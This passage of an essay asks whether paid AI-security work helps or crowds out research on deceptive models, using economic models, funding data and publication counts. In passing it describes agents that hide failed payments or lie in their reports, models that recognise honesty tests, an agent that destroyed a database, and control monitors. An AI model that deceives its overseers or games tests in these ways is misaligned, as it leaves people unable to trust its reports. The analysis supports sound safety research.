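Even if buyers paid only for work they could check, other work might still benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how people divide their effort when an employer can measure only part of their job. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach curiosity and creative thinking, paying for test scores can improve both.

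A simple version of their model, without the risk and measurement error they also consider, shows when each result occurs. Suppose a researcher puts effort *e*₁ into work that buyers can check, which pays *a* per unit, and effort *e*₂ into work that they can't check, which pays *b*. The reward *b* might come from a grant or from the researcher's own belief that the work matters. The effort costs the researcher

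*e*₁²/2 + *e*₂²/2 − *k* · *e*₁ · *e*₂

where *k* is between −1 and 1. If *k* is positive, doing more of one kind of work makes the other easier. If *k* is negative, each gets in the other's way. The researcher increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives *a* = *e*₁ − *k* · *e*₂ and *b* = *e*₂ − *k* · *e*₁. Solving these for the uncheckable work gives

*e*₂ = (*b* + *ka*) / (1 − *k*²)

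or zero if that is negative. The formula assumes that the researcher does some checkable work. If *k* is negative and nobody pays for checkable work, the researcher does none of it, and *e*₂ is simply *b*. The table compares a researcher whom nobody pays for checkable work (*a* = 0) with one who earns *a* = 1 for it. In both cases *b* is 0.2.

| *k* | Uncheckable work if *a* = 0 | Uncheckable work if *a* = 1 |
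|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

The market more than triples the work that nobody can check when *k* is 0.5, and eliminates it when *k* is −0.5. To restore that work to 0.2 in the second case, a donor would have to raise *b* from 0.2 to 0.65.

The market could help or hinder work on deceptive models. Logs that a company keeps to investigate attacks can also expose an agent's lies, and a monitoring company sees failures that researchers would like to study. But an engineer who spends a month reducing false alarms can't spend it studying scheming. Some paid work might even make deception harder to detect, for instance if later models learn to recognise a widely sold test.

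Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another. Apollo did something similar when it put product development in a separate team. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best when an important part of the work can't be measured, which is a good argument for long research grants. An employer can protect the unmeasured work by paying less for the measured work, but nobody can do this for a whole market.

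Holmström (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the example of BP, which pushed its exploration division for measurable results. This pressure probably contributed to the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Repairs to a backup system are easy to postpone under pressure because the delay may seem to carry little risk, and research on deception is easy to postpone for the same reason.

### Funding and staff since 2023

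Donors, who pay for much of the independent research on deceptive models, are giving far more than before, which suggests that the market has not drawn their interest away. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder of AI safety by far.

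| Year | Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security, field-building) | Survival and Flourishing Fund (all grants) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | $33 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | $64 million |

The 13 funders in Manifund's summary gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The totals also cover policy, training and other subjects, so funding for work on deception could have grown while its share shrank. But some of the large grants are clearly relevant to deception. Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI models safely even if the models are trying to deceive people, is getting more than $70 million over two years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30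 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports a smaller sum for another safety research group.

Gartner forecasts $2.8 billion in spending on AI security in 2026, only about one and a half times the donors' total. The two sums buy very different things, because customers' fees also cover sales, support and computing. Investors are adding a lot to the commercial side. Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports $3.6 billion in funding for ten start-ups that work on AI agent security, and says six companies announced $392 million in the week of the RSAC conference.

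Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022, according to a rough count based on organisations' websites and research. Only some of them study deception. Cyera alone had 1,100 employees in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), though much of its business is protecting ordinary data.

The supply of people can grow, however. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, offers up to $200,000 to those who switch to working full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders of new safety organisations and mentions funding of $200 million or more for the largest, which suggests it has more money than organisations able to use it. But new researchers need supervision from experienced ones, whom vendors would most like to hire.

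None of these figures shows how many researchers security vendors have hired away from work on deception. AI developers may well compete for these researchers more strongly than security vendors, since they can offer high pay and access to the most capable models. If so, demand for AI itself would be drawing researchers away, and a smaller security market would do little to bring them back.

Donors are also starting to invest in companies. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. It still mainly makes grants. A donor can pay a research group to keep studying deception, but a start-up it invests in also has to please customers.

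### What AI developers chose to study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Main topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
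| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New, safer kinds of AI | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building misaligned models in order to study them | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Only four of the 80 papers were mainly about honesty or building misaligned models to study, as *Sleeper Agents* did. Research on models' internals might also help detect lies, and the count leaves out the companies' unpublished work, but deception was clearly a small part of what they published.

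Commercial AI security is unlikely to explain why developers do little research on deceptive models. Seven of the eight large purchases of AI security start-ups in Forrester's list came in 2025, after the period that Delaney and colleagues studied. Delaney and colleagues point to the developers' incentives. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as safer, so it helps to sell the product. Building a deceptive model for research does little for the product and might alarm the public. It could also encourage regulation, or help to show in court that the developer knew about a danger.

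Honesty research attracts commercial interest for some of the same reasons as research on human feedback. Customers want fewer invented facts, and companies can sell a more reliable model in markets such as healthcare. Delaney and colleagues expect less commercial interest in theoretical work on extracting information that a model has but leaves out of its answers.

Developers' incentives matter so much because developers control training. The travel insurer can refuse to buy a model that hides failed payments, but neither it nor its guardrail vendor can change the rewards that led the model to hide them. Buyers can influence training only if developers expect to lose sales over deception, which buyers rarely notice.

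Delaney and colleagues thought that research on deliberately misaligned models might progress slowly without support from governments, donors or academics. That view now looks somewhat too pessimistic, since OpenAI has worked with Apollo on two studies of why models deceive and how training affects it. Work on controlling untrusted models has changed even more. One control method uses a weaker but trusted model to check a stronger model's code. The three developers had published no papers on control by July 2024, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each built a monitor for their coding agents, and Apollo was selling one. Companies want such monitors for ordinary reasons, such as to avoid losing their databases. This is probably the clearest case of commercial demand increasing work on a problem that already mattered to people worried about deception.

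### Safetywashing

Counts of safety papers and grants can mislead if some of the work would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. The paper is about AI developers and researchers, and it predates most of today's security products.

For each of dozens of language models, the researchers combined scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical.

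The correlations were 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two popular measures of alignment with human preferences. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two alignment measures looked much like tests of ability. A company could therefore do better on either of them by training a larger model. Work on human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, has much the same aim as these benchmarks. Some of those 31 papers may describe work that the developers would have done anyway to sell better chatbots.

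One reply is that greater ability can prevent harm. PocketOS lost its database because an agent misread its task, and a more capable agent might not have done so. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems have fewer random accidents. But they argue that developers will improve ability whatever safety researchers do, so safety research should achieve something beyond those improvements.

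Later research on scheming also showed that when more capable models do better on a test of honesty, they may be more honest or just better at recognising the test. A correlation with ability can't distinguish these explanations. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out.

### Would competition produce enough safety?

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) is more optimistic about what buyers can achieve. In his economic model, one AI developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to deal with customers. A chatbot cuts an agency's costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency is then fined or its reputation suffers.

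Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training. The developer's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency but suits its business better. The developer first decides how much to invest, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies then choose their own safety investment and compete for customers.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others. But the developer may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. The agencies could all gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but each bargains alone.

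Tsoy's model includes a harmless kind of crowding out. When the developer invests more in safety, the agencies may invest less, but the combined level of safety never falls.

The model applies less well to deception. Tsoy considers lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that accidents cost the firm money, whereas an insurer that never notices a false summary has no such cost to avoid. Suppose a firm notices one deception in twenty, and so sees only a twentieth of the cost that safety training could prevent. In Tsoy's formula, the amount of safety training a firm wants is proportional to that cost raised to the power 1/(1 + *β*), where *β* describes how quickly extra training reduces accidents. If *β* is 1, the firm would want only about 22% as much training as it would if it noticed every deception.

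Harm to other people creates a similar gap. Tsoy's main welfare measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, but he adds it in an appendix. Including it strengthens the case for investing in safety if training can prevent most of the harm. But safer chatbots also lead firms to sell more, so if much of the harm is unavoidable, the extra use could cause more harm than the training prevents. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay had a related worry, that safety monitors would mainly encourage companies to use more AI.

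Making the developer share the firms' existing liability would change little in Tsoy's model, because the developer would pass the cost on through higher fees. New liability would increase safety investment if training could prevent most of the accidents. A legal minimum for safety could also increase investment, but too strict a minimum might drive the developer out of the market. These remedies depend on somebody detecting the harm, so they would work better for bad legal advice than for an agent that hides its failures.

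### The renamed safety institutes

Governments have also shifted their emphasis from safety to security, for reasons that seem to have little to do with what companies buy. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* connects the UK's change with a wider political shift. Shortly before that change, both countries had declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety regulation.

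Chris Sestito, the chief executive of the security vendor HiddenLayer, was among those who objected to a narrow meaning of safety. He told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, when it also includes matters such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models. As a vendor, he could have welcomed governments' new interest in security, so his objection is weak evidence against the idea that vendors want buyers to forget about safety.

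Both bodies continued to work on misbehaving models after they were renamed. The British institute later tested models for cheating. It also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund. The American centre is working with two other government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, on a programme that funds university research into how models work and how to control them.

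The new names may still have discouraged some researchers or made safety work harder to fund. If so, we would expect less research on deception after early 2025 even if companies had never bought guardrails. Anyone who finds such a decline will have to separate the effect of politics from that of the market.

### Rogue agents and insiders

Incidents in 2026, such as those at PocketOS in April and Hugging Face in July, gave companies reason to worry about AI systems that do harm without an attacker. Such incidents can increase total effort because they lead companies to pay for monitors and logs. In the multitask model, they raise the payment for checkable work, which also helps against deception if the same monitors can catch lies.

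The incidents are less useful as a warning about lies that cause no visible damage. A CISO who plans around them could spend a lot on stopping destructive commands and still not check whether agents' reports are true.

Some companies have also begun to fund research directly. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts, promised $5 million for research on subjects including misalignment and models' awareness of tests. Both commitments followed the summer's incidents, though the incidents may not have caused them. Companies may lose interest. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up a safety fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, but the fund has announced no grants in 2026 and appears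 to be winding down.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). Thinking about agents this way could direct more attention to deception. Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

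Nadella's two dangers don't include an insider who lies without anyone else's influence. But companies already know that employees sometimes lie this way, and they have budgets and routines for dealing with it. For example, one person enters a payment and another approves it, and an auditor compares the accounts with the bank statements. If the travel insurer treated its claims agent like a clerk who handles money, it would routinely check the weekly summaries.
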